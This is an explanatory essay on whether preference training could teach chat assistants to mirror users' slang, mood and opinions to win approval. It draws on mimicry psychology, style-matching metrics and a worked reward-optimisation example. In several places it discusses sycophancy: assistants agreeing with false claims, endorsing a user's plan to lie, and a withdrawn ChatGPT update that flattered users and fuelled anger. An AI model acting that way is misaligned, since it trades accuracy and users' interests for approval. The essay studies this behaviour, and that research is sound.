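# Could preference-trained assistants learn mimicry as a route to approval?

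## Kinds of mirroring and how assistants are trained on approval

Mirroring means matching the words, style, mood or movements of the person one is interacting with. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and they commonly believe that people like and help those who copy them. Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human approval. People compare or rate replies, and the company adjusts the underlying language model to produce more of the kinds of replies they prefer. If mirroring does win approval, this training could teach an assistant to echo its users whether or not that helps them.

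Suppose a user types, "ngl my boss moved the deadline up AGAIN, im cooked, whole week is trash, what do i even do". An assistant might answer, "Ugh yeah, you're kinda cooked ngl, that week is trash. List what you must finish by Friday, then ask your boss tonight which of the rest can wait." Or it might answer, "Here is one way to handle the new deadline. List what you must finish by Friday, then ask your boss tonight which of the rest can wait." The replies differ only in their openings, and the first copies both the user's slang and the user's gloom. A person who prefers the first reply could be responding to the repeated words, the casual style or the shared mood.

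### What can be mirrored

Psychologists use the word mimicry for copying another person's movements, expressions or words, usually without that person noticing. The best-known research concerns the body. *Restricting movements of lower face leaves recognition of emotional vocalizations intact* lists posture, hand gestures, head movements, voice, facial expressions and even pupil size among the things people copy. Facial mimicry is mostly too weak to see with the naked eye, so researchers record the electrical activity of the face muscles. A text assistant has no face or posture, so findings about bodies apply to it only by analogy.

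Verbal mimicry, which is closer to the case of assistants, is repeating another person's words or phrases back to them. It happens without any plan to please. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) recounts an older experiment in which researchers telephoned shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers who heard "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock". Mirroring is hard to measure by counting repeated words, because a relevant reply has to repeat some of them. An answer about a deadline will contain the word "deadline" whether or not the speaker wants approval.

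Partly for that reason, researchers often look at function words, the small words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations that carry grammar more than topic. The usual scheme has nine classes, which contained 451 words in the version Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used. People do not keep track of these words, yet they adjust their use of them to the person they are talking to. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) describes style matching as a matter of how people communicate rather than what they communicate. Linguists call the wider process accommodation, in which a speaker may move towards a partner's way of talking (convergence) or away from it (divergence). Researchers have long disputed whether convergence is a bid for approval, an aid to comprehension or just a reflex.

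Affective mirroring is matching the other person's emotional tone, such as answering gloom with gloom or excitement with excitement. According to *Does the Goal Matter?*, some researchers treat facial mimicry in people as an unemotional, reflex-like copying of the expression, while others treat it as a sign that the observer has begun to share the feeling. With an assistant, we can inspect only the text. Matching a mood also differs from acknowledging it. "That sounds like a hard week", said calmly, recognises the user's mood without adopting it, while "that week is trash" adopts it.

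Finally, an assistant can mirror a user's opinions. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement exactly for questions with a right answer. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y\* the true answer, agreement is sycophantic when y = c but c ≠ y\*, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. Agreement with a true claim is genuine. This test doesn't work for mirrored slang, pronoun use or gloom, because they have no correct level to compare a reply with.

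In practice, an assistant can also match a user's style without matching their opinion, or the reverse. Suppose the user with the deadline adds, "gonna tell him the file got corrupted, thats fine right". The reply "nah dont, he'll just ask for the file lol" copies the style but rejects the plan, while "That seems a reasonable approach" endorses the lie without copying the style. A single reply can also do both, as in "ugh yeah totally, he deserves it". Much of the published work on language models concerns agreement, and evidence that raters reward agreement does not yet show that they reward matching slang.

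Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is a kind of mirroring or the reverse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as a subset of mirroring and divide it into agreement sycophancy (overly affirming or flattering the user) and perspective sycophancy (slanting an explanation towards the user's viewpoint). *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* instead treats mimicry as one of many kinds of sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) borrows an older division of ingratiation into flattery, conformity of opinion and changes in how one presents oneself. Style matching fits best under self-presentation, whereas research on language models has mostly examined conformity of opinion.

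Mirroring is hardest to distinguish from sycophancy when feelings are involved. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores four social forms of sycophancy: validating the user's perspective or behaviour, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of a situation, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever party the user is. Validation can look just like affective mirroring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, lists "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the update's faults, alongside flattery. An angry reply to an angry user matches the user's tone, and it usually also implies that the user is right to be angry. A study that scores only tone matching or only validation will miss part of this behaviour.

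### From raw text to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairly complete public description of how developers made one assistant, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper is old by the standards of the field, but the order of the steps is still a good guide.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. This stage doesn't use anyone's approval, but the model may still learn mirroring because the text includes conversations, and people in conversation converge. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found matching function words even between characters in film scripts, although the scriptwriter isn't seeking the approval of anyone in the scene. A model that predicts dialogue well should therefore learn some convergence before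 any rater sees its output. Consistent with this, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) found that models with pretraining alone mostly converged more than their instruction-tuned versions.

The next step is instruction tuning, because a pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. People write examples of good replies to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. If the writers echo the user's phrasing, the model will learn to do that too.

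Then the developer collects preference data, records of which of several model replies people chose or rated higher. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Labelers don't give reasons for their choices that the model could learn from. If the preferred reply was both more accurate and chattier, the comparison counts in favor of both qualities.

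From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and produces a single number. Training pushes the numbers apart in such a way that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of 2 about 88%. These predictions are far from perfect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the people they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of new people 70% of the time, which is about as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

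The final stage is preference training itself. The model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from its starting point, because a model trained on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of replies. The theory of reward optimisation shows fairly precisely how far this stage can enlarge a small preference.

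Developers now combine human approval with many other training signals. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the replies, and that their relative weights shape the result. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, though the company still engages crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection". Companies rarely publish how much weight they give human approval, so it is hard to draw conclusions about any particular assistant on sale today from the 2022 recipe.

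### Whose approval counts

In the psychology of mirroring, the person who comes to like the mimic is usually the one who was copied, but any mimicry in an assistant's replies is often rated by someone other than the person being copied.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers. They note that the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", and so might misjudge what a user wanted. This affects mirroring more directly, because a contractor comparing the two replies about the deadline is not stressed, did not write "im cooked", and does not see their own style reflected back. The contractor may find the slang charming or unprofessional. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a similar arrangement in its own tests. Crowd workers saw a prompt and the replies, chose the better one, and were told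 not to check facts against outside sources.

Mirroring may also affect bystanders' opinions. *Mimicry Is Presidential* (2015), a study of election debates, starts from the prediction that bystanders will think more highly of a speaker who matches an opponent's style, because matching suggests an ability to take the other's perspective. This mechanism differs from the warmth people feel when they are copied, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

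Some paid raters do judge replies to their own messages. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two candidate replies at each turn, so they could have felt mirrored. Roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers counted, so the tastes of a small group could have mattered a good deal. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also has paid participants write their own prompts and rate the answers. Because they were paid £9 an hour and took part in sessions of about 70 minutes, they may have brought less of their real troubles to the conversation than ordinary users do.

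The other kind of approval comes from ordinary users, who rate replies to messages they sent because they wanted an answer. The OpenAI update of April 2025 added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a more developed version at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could react to a reply with a heart, and the team built a reward model that estimates how likely a reply is to get one, based on up to ten turns of conversation and the latest exchange. In training, they gave this score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both as judged by expert annotators.

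Hearts come from the person the assistant did or did not mirror, so they are the closest thing in training to the approval that psychologists study. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and hearts cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often leave them to close a conversation warmly. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly about conversations in which tone matters a great deal, but the developer may then apply it to other kinds of conversation.

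### Two ways to measure matching

Two formulas recur in research on matching language. The simpler is language style matching (LSM), a score of how similarly two speakers use function words, which *Language style matching predicts relationship initiation and stability* (2011) applied to speed dates and to couples' instant messages. For one class of words, let a be the percentage of one speaker's words that fall in the class and b the percentage for the other speaker. Then

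LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

If pronouns make up 8% of a user's words and 6% of the assistant's, the difference is 2, the sum is 14, and the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Identical rates give a score of 1. Researchers average the scores across the word classes.

LSM has two weaknesses that matter for chatbots. Swapping the speakers leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show who adapted to whom. The score can also be high when neither speaker adapted, because two strangers writing ordinary English will both use plenty of pronouns. A raw 0.86 therefore means little without a baseline from randomly paired texts, which Blevins and colleagues include. *Mimicry Is Presidential* also cautions that a high score doesn't prove rapport, the felt smoothness and closeness of an interaction; rivals in a debate can match each other closely.

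The second measure deals with direction. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee define the convergence of a replier towards the person who spoke first as

P(reply has the feature | prompt has it) − P(reply has the feature).

In a hypothetical set of 200 exchanges, 80 of the user's messages contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and so do 56 (70%) of the replies to those messages. Of all 200 replies, 100 contain a negation, a base rate of 50%. The assistant's convergence towards the user on this feature is therefore 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A negative value would mean divergence. Reversing the roles gives the user's convergence towards the assistant, which may differ. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) uses the measure in this way to compare ChatGPT with its users.

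Because the formula subtracts the replier's own habits, an assistant doesn't score higher just for using negations constantly. The subtraction also limits how high the score can go. If 98% of an assistant's replies contain an article, which is easy when replies run to several paragraphs, convergence on articles cannot exceed 0.02 however closely the assistant follows its user. Shared topic can inflate the score, most obviously for nouns. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this in their film dialogues by skipping a line to compare utterances further apart in the same conversation. Convergence fell for every class of function word, so topic alone could not explain it.

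Neither formula measures mood or opinion. To measure these, researchers need human ratings, a second language model as judge, or a test of whether the answer changes when the user's stated view changes.

### What would have to be true

For preference training to teach mimicry as a route to approval, four things must hold together.

First, mirroring must raise the approval of whoever does the rating. Experiments on people often measure something else, such as rapport or compliance (doing what another person asks or wants, like tipping or donating). A larger tip for a waiter who mirrors customers is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a rater comparing two written replies would prefer the one that mirrors.

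Second, the effect must appear in the preference data. Raters have to see replies that differ in how much they mirror the user, and choose the reply with more mirroring often enough for the pattern to be detectable despite chance and differences in accuracy and length.

Third, training must amplify the mirroring. The assistant should mirror more after preference training than before, and more than it would have if the reward had ignored mirroring. A high convergence score in a finished chatbot does not show this, since some of the matching could be left over from pretraining.

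Fourth, the result must not simply be useful adaptation. An assistant mirrors its user when it answers a Spanish question in Spanish or adopts a customer's name for a machine part to avoid confusion, and both replies would deserve the approval they earned. Mirroring is approval-seeking only when the model does it because approval rewarded it and it makes the reply no more useful. In the deadline exchange, the advice was the same both times, so the slang and gloom would be useful only if they helped the user understand the advice or act on it.

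## Why mirroring might please people and why training might select it

If people like being mirrored, the reason they like it partly determines whether a rater would prefer the slangy, gloomy reply about the deadline. Psychologists have proposed quite different reasons, and some would not apply to text on a screen or to a rater who is reading someone else's conversation.

### Copying and liking

One well-known account explains why people copy others, but not why mirroring pleases anyone. Chartrand and Bargh (1999) argue in *The Chameleon Effect* that seeing an action makes a person more likely to perform it, because the mind uses overlapping representations for perceiving and producing behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people typed a practised sequence of left and right key presses. Just as they pressed the second key, an extra arrow flashed up, which they had to add to the end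 of the sequence. They got the arrow wrong more often when it matched the key they were pressing, possibly because one representation could not be used for both perceiving and acting at once. On this account, copying is a by-product of perception and needs no reward.

*The chameleon effect as social glue* proposes that copying creates affiliation, that people express affiliation by copying, and that the habit may once have helped humans survive because it helped them communicate. The usual evidence is Chartrand and Bargh's finding that people liked a stranger more if the stranger had copied their posture and movements.

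If copying helps people bond, its effect should depend on their relationship. *Where is the love?* (van Baaren, Janssen and colleagues, 2009) reviews studies in which people copied someone more when they wanted to get along with them, and less when they disliked the person or the person's ethnic group. It also describes research in which people liked members of an outside group less after being mimicked by them. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) suggests that people may come to place humans in one group and machines in another. With users who do, an assistant might gain little approval by mirroring them, or even lose some.

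Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, compare three mechanisms that could produce the liking, and each has different implications for a chatbot:

- A specialised system for body movements would give a text assistant no advantage at all.
- A general social-learning system, which leads people to prefer others who resemble them in movements, tastes or values, could extend to text as long as the user treats the assistant somewhat like a person.
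- A general liking for predictable events would work for machines as well as people, since a phone that opens the right app is also predictable. Faster and closer copying should then always be better.

Evidence on timing counts against the predictability account. In a virtual-reality experiment that Wicher and colleagues describe, 30% of participants noticed a character copying their head movements with a one-second delay, compared with 4% with a three-second delay. People who notice tend to trust the copier less. Wicher and colleagues therefore favour social learning and propose a "sweet spot", where some copying pleases people but too much puts them off. The evidence on noticing is thin, though. They found only one study that directly tested awareness of copied movements, and none of its participants reported noticing. Telling participants beforehand how mimicry affects liking removed that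 effect.

A written reply stays on the screen just below the message it copies. Users can take their time comparing the two, so they may notice an assistant copying them more easily than they would notice a person doing it in face-to-face conversation.

### Similarity, approval and understanding

Mirroring may also please people because they like those who resemble them. *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 investigations and found that attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity. These are large correlations for social psychology. However, the effect of actual similarity was smaller in studies where the people had interacted. Most of this research also concerns shared attitudes and traits, so we can't assume the figures apply to shared slang or pronouns.

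Psychologists disagree about why similarity attracts. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) compares two explanations using 240 laboratory studies. In the reinforcement model, agreement is rewarding in itself because it confirms a person's view of the world. In the information-processing account, similarity is evidence about what the other person is like. If agreement is rewarding in itself, nearly any mirroring could please. If similarity works as information, mirroring should please only when it reveals something, and an assistant that mirrors everybody reveals very little by mirroring one user. The information-processing account would fit the finding, reported by Wicher and colleagues, that people warm more to someone who shares a rare preference than a common one.

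Communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles and others have developed over 50 years, began from the idea that similarity attracts, but it puts more weight on speakers' motives. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland argue that convergence, or speaking more like one's partner, often reflects a desire for approval, which may be unconscious. If so, speakers who need more approval should converge more, and some of the research they review fits this prediction. People who scored high on a need for approval moved closer to their partner's loudness and pause length, and salespeople in Taiwan switched towards their customers' language more than customers switched towards theirs. Listeners may also reward convergence, since people were more likely to volunteer help to a man who talked at their own speed.

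Giles and colleagues admit that they infer the approval motive largely from these good results. They also note that a practical goal can explain some convergence better. A salesperson, for example, may simply want the sale. Motive matters less in preference training, because the raters' approval directly shapes the model's behaviour whether or not the model has anything like a desire to please.

Mirroring may also please people because it makes conversation easier to follow. Garrod and Pickering (2004), in *Why is conversation so easy?*, argue that partners who reuse each other's words and sentence structures come to picture the situation in the same way. In one example, two players are describing their positions in a maze. One says that a box sticking out on the far right is like a "right indicator", the other agrees, and the first then uses the phrase as a name for such boxes. Both can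 now say less and still be understood. Reusing words and structures in this way does not require goodwill, since people who are arguing or lying still have to understand each other.

*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), a longer statement of the theory, describes this alignment as largely automatic. A published reply, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), objects that much of dialogue also depends on processes that are less automatic, though not fully deliberate. Either way, alignment should reduce misunderstandings, and the benefit should come from sharing the words the task depends on. An assistant that adopts the user's name for a project saves them both some trouble, but copying "ngl" does not. The benefit should also be smaller for an outsider, such as a contractor rating someone else's chat, because overhearers struggle to follow conversations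 they took no part in, as Garrod and Pickering point out.

### When mirroring should backfire

Accommodation theory also predicts that convergence can do harm. Giles and Gardikiotis summarise the current version, in which convergence brings rapport and understanding only when it is well calibrated. Overaccommodation happens when listeners feel that a speaker has adjusted to them more than they wanted. Giles and colleagues describe nurses who used baby talk with elderly residents of institutions, whatever the residents' abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, while some who were much less able found it comforting.

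The nurses were adapting to a category rather than a person, which Giles and colleagues regard as common. In their examples, speakers shift towards how they think their partner talks, and they often base that belief on a stereotype. A reward model could produce a similar error, because it learns from many people's ratings and applies the same preferences to everyone who writes in a similar style. If raters enjoyed heavy slang in replies to slangy messages, every user who typed "im cooked" would get it, including those who found it patronising. People may forgive some of this in machines, since participants in an experiment that Giles and Gardikiotis cite rated social robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that accommodated too little.

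Mirroring can also do harm by making an assistant inconsistent. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) starts from expectancy violation theory, which holds that people react badly when a partner breaks their expectations. Users of a companion chatbot may expect a stable personality. If the chatbot follows their style from turn to turn, it can match them closely on average and still seem incoherent. If the user with the deadline writes two messages in slang, pastes in a formal draft to their boss, and then goes back to slang, an assistant that followed each change would sound like two different people.

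Brandt and Wang add that users may mistake hidden adaptation for randomness. If they are right, the drawbacks of mirroring should grow over a conversation, and a rater who compares two replies to a single message would never see them. Training on such comparisons could therefore reward mirroring that users later dislike.

### What training does with a small preference

Suppose that, for any of these reasons, raters lean slightly towards replies that mirror. In the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used, the developer trains the model to score highly but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, π(y|x) the same probability after training, and r(x,y) the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

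Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each π(y|x) while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, r(x,y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] has the same value for every reply. Solving for π gives the best policy, which is the field's term for a model's way of choosing replies:

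π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy reweights the starting model's replies, so it can make an occasional habit very common but can't produce a reply that the starting model would never give.

Suppose every reply is either mirrored or plain, and mirrored replies make up 30% of the starting model's output and win 55% of comparisons with plain ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts reward scores into preference probabilities, this win rate implies a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of a mirrored reply by exp(0.20/β). The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. With β = 1, they rise to 0.52, a share of about 34%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the odds rise to 3.19, a share of about 76%.

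| Comparisons won by mirrored replies | Share of mirrored replies after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 32% | 49% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% |

Raters who chose mirrored replies 55% of the time, or 11 times out of 20, might not know they preferred them. A minority of raters could also produce that win rate. If one rater in ten always picked the mirrored reply and the other nine chose at random, mirrored replies would win 55% of the time, and training would then increase mirroring for everybody. The few workers who produced most of Anthropic's comparisons could have had an effect like this.

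Among other things, these figures assume that the reward follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model has learned the gap correctly. A reward model that failed to detect a preference as weak as 55% would leave the share at 30%, and one that overestimated it would push the share higher.

The calculation also assumes that there are only two kinds of reply and that all replies of one kind earn the same reward. Real replies differ in accuracy and in other ways. If accuracy varies in the same way among mirrored and plain replies, its effect cancels out and the result holds, but otherwise the result can change substantially. Suppose every mirrored reply scores 0.2, while half of the plain ones score 0 and the other half, which contain a useful fact, score 0.4. The two kinds have the same average reward, but at β = 0.1 training cuts the mirrored share from 30% to about 10%, because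 it strongly favours the highest-scoring replies, which are all plain.

The last assumption is that training fully optimises the model. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps, so a real model may not reach the optimum. The value of β also means little without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The example shows that a slight preference can have a large effect, but it doesn't estimate the size of that effect in any actual assistant.

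### Matching the user or just sounding friendly

Whether a reply mirrors depends on the user, though the example so far has treated mirroring as a property of the reply alone. "You're kinda cooked ngl" mirrors a user who writes that way and clashes with one who writes in full, formal sentences. To mirror, a model must therefore learn to adjust its style to each user. A fixed friendly style is simpler to learn and could earn much of the same approval.

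A preference for casual replies and a preference for matching replies lead to different behaviour. Suppose half the users write casually and half formally, the starting model gives casual replies 30% of the time to both groups, and β = 0.1. If raters pick casual replies 55% of the time whoever wrote the prompt, the casual share rises to 76% for both groups. Convergence, in the directional measure of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, is zero because the assistant is just as casual with formal users. If raters instead pick the matching style 55% of the time, the casual share rises to 76% for casual users and falls to 5% for formal ones. The average across all users is about 41%, so convergence on casual style is 0.76 − 0.41 = 0.35.

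Which of these happens depends a good deal on who does the rating. Contractors who judge other people's conversations apply their own tastes to every prompt, which trains the model towards a constant style. They could still reward matching if they thought it suited the user, but they would not feel the pleasure of being copied themselves.

*Imagining is Not Observing* gives some reason to doubt that imagination makes up for this. In its online experiment, 292 people did short relaxation exercises and then rated a man they saw on screen. Liking averaged 6.57 out of 9 when they watched him copy the exercises, 5.77 when they looked at his photo and imagined him copying them, and 5.26 when they only looked at the photo. The gap between the last two could easily be chance. Imagining a stranger copying an exercise is very different from rating a chat, though.

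When users rate replies to their own messages, as with the hearts that Meta collected, approval can vary with the user's style, and the reward model's input includes the message that reveals that style. This kind of data is the most likely to teach a model to match the user. It could do so even if nobody enjoys being copied, because people may like reading the style they write in, whether casual or formal. Training would produce the same mirroring whether users liked being copied or just liked that style, although psychologists would count only the first as an effect of mimicry.

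### Other sources of the same behaviour

An assistant may mirror its users for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Each leaves different traces.

The most obvious alternative is that mirroring is left over from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue in the style of the preceding text. Mirroring of this kind should be present before preference training and should not grow during it. Blevins and colleagues found convergence in pretrained models, which shows how strong this tendency can be. It should also extend to any text in the conversation, whoever wrote it. If a user writes casually but pastes in a long legal letter, a model that only continues text should drift towards the letter's style as well, whereas a model that has learned to please should follow the user's. A model could also learn mirroring from the example replies used in instruction tuning. This is harder to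 detect with the same test, because people wrote those replies for users, but the mirroring should appear as soon as instruction tuning ends, before preference training begins.

Explicit instructions can also produce mirroring. A company may tell its assistant to match the user's tone, either in hidden text placed before each conversation or in written rules used during training. Mirroring that comes from hidden text should stop if someone deletes the text or changes it to require a neutral tone. Training rules are harder to rule out as a cause, because a model rewarded for following a rule about tone will mirror even when the conversation doesn't include the rule. Only the company's training records, or a training run without the rule, could show where the behaviour came from.

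Useful adaptation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it also earns approval. If the assistant mirrors users to help them, the mirroring should be concentrated in the words that matter for the task, as Garrod and Pickering's theory implies, and users should make fewer mistakes or finish sooner because of it. It should also persist if the developer rewards only completed tasks, regardless of whether users liked the reply. Mirroring learned for approval should extend to slang, a gloomy tone and other features that don't help with the task. The two are easiest to tell apart when copying would do harm. If a user calls a machine part by another part's name, a helpful assistant points out the confusion, while one that mirrors for approval may keep using the wrong name.

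If assistants learn to mirror because it wins approval, they should mirror more when mirroring is rewarded more. A developer could test this by training two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, using mirrored and plain replies that are equally useful. Mirrored replies would win 55% of comparisons in one copy's preference data and 50% in the other's. Under the assumptions of the worked example, with β = 0.1, the first copy would end up mirroring in 76% of its replies and the second in 30%. Continuation habits, instructions and usefulness would be the same for both copies, so they could not explain the difference.

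## Laboratory experiments on copied posture, movement and emotion

The belief that people like those who copy them rests largely on experiments on physical mimicry. Typically, an actor copies the way a participant sits and fidgets, and the participant then rates the actor. These experiments show how reliable the effect is in the setting that made it famous, and how easily a badly chosen comparison can make it seem present when it isn't. They don't show how someone would rate the slangy reply about the deadline.

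### Describing photographs with a stranger

Chartrand and Bargh tested whether copying affects liking in the second of the three experiments in their 1999 paper. Each participant, a psychology student, spent 15 minutes taking turns describing photographs with a confederate, a woman who posed as another student but worked for the researchers. The confederate copied the posture, movements and mannerisms of 37 participants. With the other 35, she sat in a relaxed position with both feet on the floor and her hands on the photographs or in her lap. With both groups, she kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact. Participants then privately rated how likable the confederate was and how smoothly the interaction had gone, on scales from 1 to 9. They also answered eight other questions, which the researchers included to disguise the purpose.

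Liking averaged 6.62 when the confederate copied and 5.91 when she did not. The averages for smoothness were 6.76 and 6.02. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, gives an effect size (d) of about 0.56 for liking and 0.48 for smoothness, which most psychologists would call medium-sized. The sample was small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for liking runs from about 0.1 to 1.0, so the true effect could have been barely noticeable or very large.

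Earlier experiments had produced less consistent results. In a 1969 experiment that Chartrand and Bargh describe, a confederate copied the gestures of one of his two interviewers. That interviewer did not like him any more than the other did, but thought he was better informed and his ideas were sounder. Similarly, a rater who judges an assistant's reply to be more accurate may be responding partly to its manner.

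Copying may also build rapport only when people interact. Among strangers who sat in the same waiting room, similar posture was associated with less rapport. Chartrand and Bargh discounted this result because the strangers were not interacting. Contractors who rate other people's chats aren't interacting with the assistant either, so copying may not build rapport with them.

### What the comparison group experienced

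In the photograph experiment, people preferred a confederate who copied them to one who sat still. This does not quite show that copying pleases people. If people copy each other all the time in ordinary conversation, someone who never does so may seem cold. Participants could have marked down the still confederate for this without especially liking the one who copied them.

Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020), in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, explain why this design probably exaggerates the benefit. The confederate has to know whether she is supposed to copy, so her expectations may make her warmer when she does. When she is not supposed to copy, she must suppress something she would normally do without thinking, and the effort may make her awkward. Above all, they argue, a partner who refuses to mimic is copying less than people normally do. The experiment therefore compares more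 mimicry than usual with less than usual, and cannot show which of the two changed the ratings.

Chartrand and Bargh anticipated part of this problem. They told the confederates to sit in a relaxed way in both conditions, and they filmed 22 sessions, 11 per condition, for two judges who did not know the hypothesis. The judges' ratings of eye contact, smiling, friendliness and apparent liking for the participant did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is some evidence that the confederates were not warmer in one condition than in the other. However, with so few sessions, the check could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. The judges also did not rate how stiff or lively the confederates seemed, which sitting still is most likely to change.

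A test of chatbots could have the same ambiguity, because raters who prefer the slangy reply about the deadline may only be penalising a stiff alternative. Adding a third reply, casual but in different slang from the user's, would help to show whether raters are rewarding mimicry or just penalising stiffness.

### Copying by computer

Virtual reality offers a better control, because a character that doesn't copy the participant can move as naturally as one that does. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a computer-controlled character argue a case to participants in an immersive virtual environment. For some participants, the character repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it used movements recorded from another participant. The copying character was more persuasive and received better ratings. Because a computer controlled both characters, a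 confederate's expectations could not have influenced the conversation. According to The Psychologist, the researchers thought programs that copy their users might become common in online chat rooms and video games.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In one later study, copying made participants like and trust a character more when it had one appearance, but made no significant difference when it had another. Hale and Hamilton (2016) review these mixed results in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* and add two experiments that adapt the photograph task for virtual reality.

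In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 50 participants each met two characters. One copied the participant's head and torso movements after one or three seconds, and the other played back movements recorded from a pilot participant. Participants felt more rapport with the character that copied them, at 0.69 against 0.63 on a continuous scale of agreement. The p-value was 0.02, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if copying made no difference. But the Bayes factor was only about three, meaning that the data were about three times as probable if copying had an effect as if it had none. Hale and Hamilton call this weak evidence.

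Rapport was also the only one of five ratings of the characters that copying significantly changed. The other four were trust, perceived similarity, smoothness and the feeling of overlap between oneself and the character. If copying had no effect and the five ratings were independent, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 about 23% of the time. People's answers to such questions tend to be correlated, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower, but one significant result out of five is not very persuasive.

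The researchers preregistered the second experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Forty participants, of European or East Asian background, each met four characters, two of which copied them after a three-second delay. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often participants approached a character in a virtual maze or followed its advice there. Whether the character appeared to share the participant's background made no significant difference, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that mimicry works better between members of the same group.

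Still, the second experiment is weaker evidence against an effect than it may sound. All three ratings slightly favoured the characters that copied, and the difference in trust was close to significant (p = 0.06). The Bayes factors for ratings and maze behaviour favoured no effect, but some only weakly. The lowest was just above 1.6, and the one for rapport was 3.74. If an effect and no effect are considered equally likely at the start, a Bayes factor of 1.6 raises the probability of no effect to about 62%, and one of 3.74 raises it to about 79%.

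The sample may also have been too small. Hale and Hamilton calculated a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their first experiment, but this looks too high. In that experiment, copying shifted rapport by about a third of a standard deviation, measured on the difference between each person's two ratings. A simple paired comparison of 40 people would detect a shift of that size only a little over half the time. The second experiment should have had a better chance because each participant met two characters of each kind, but even on favourable assumptions that chance was around 80%.

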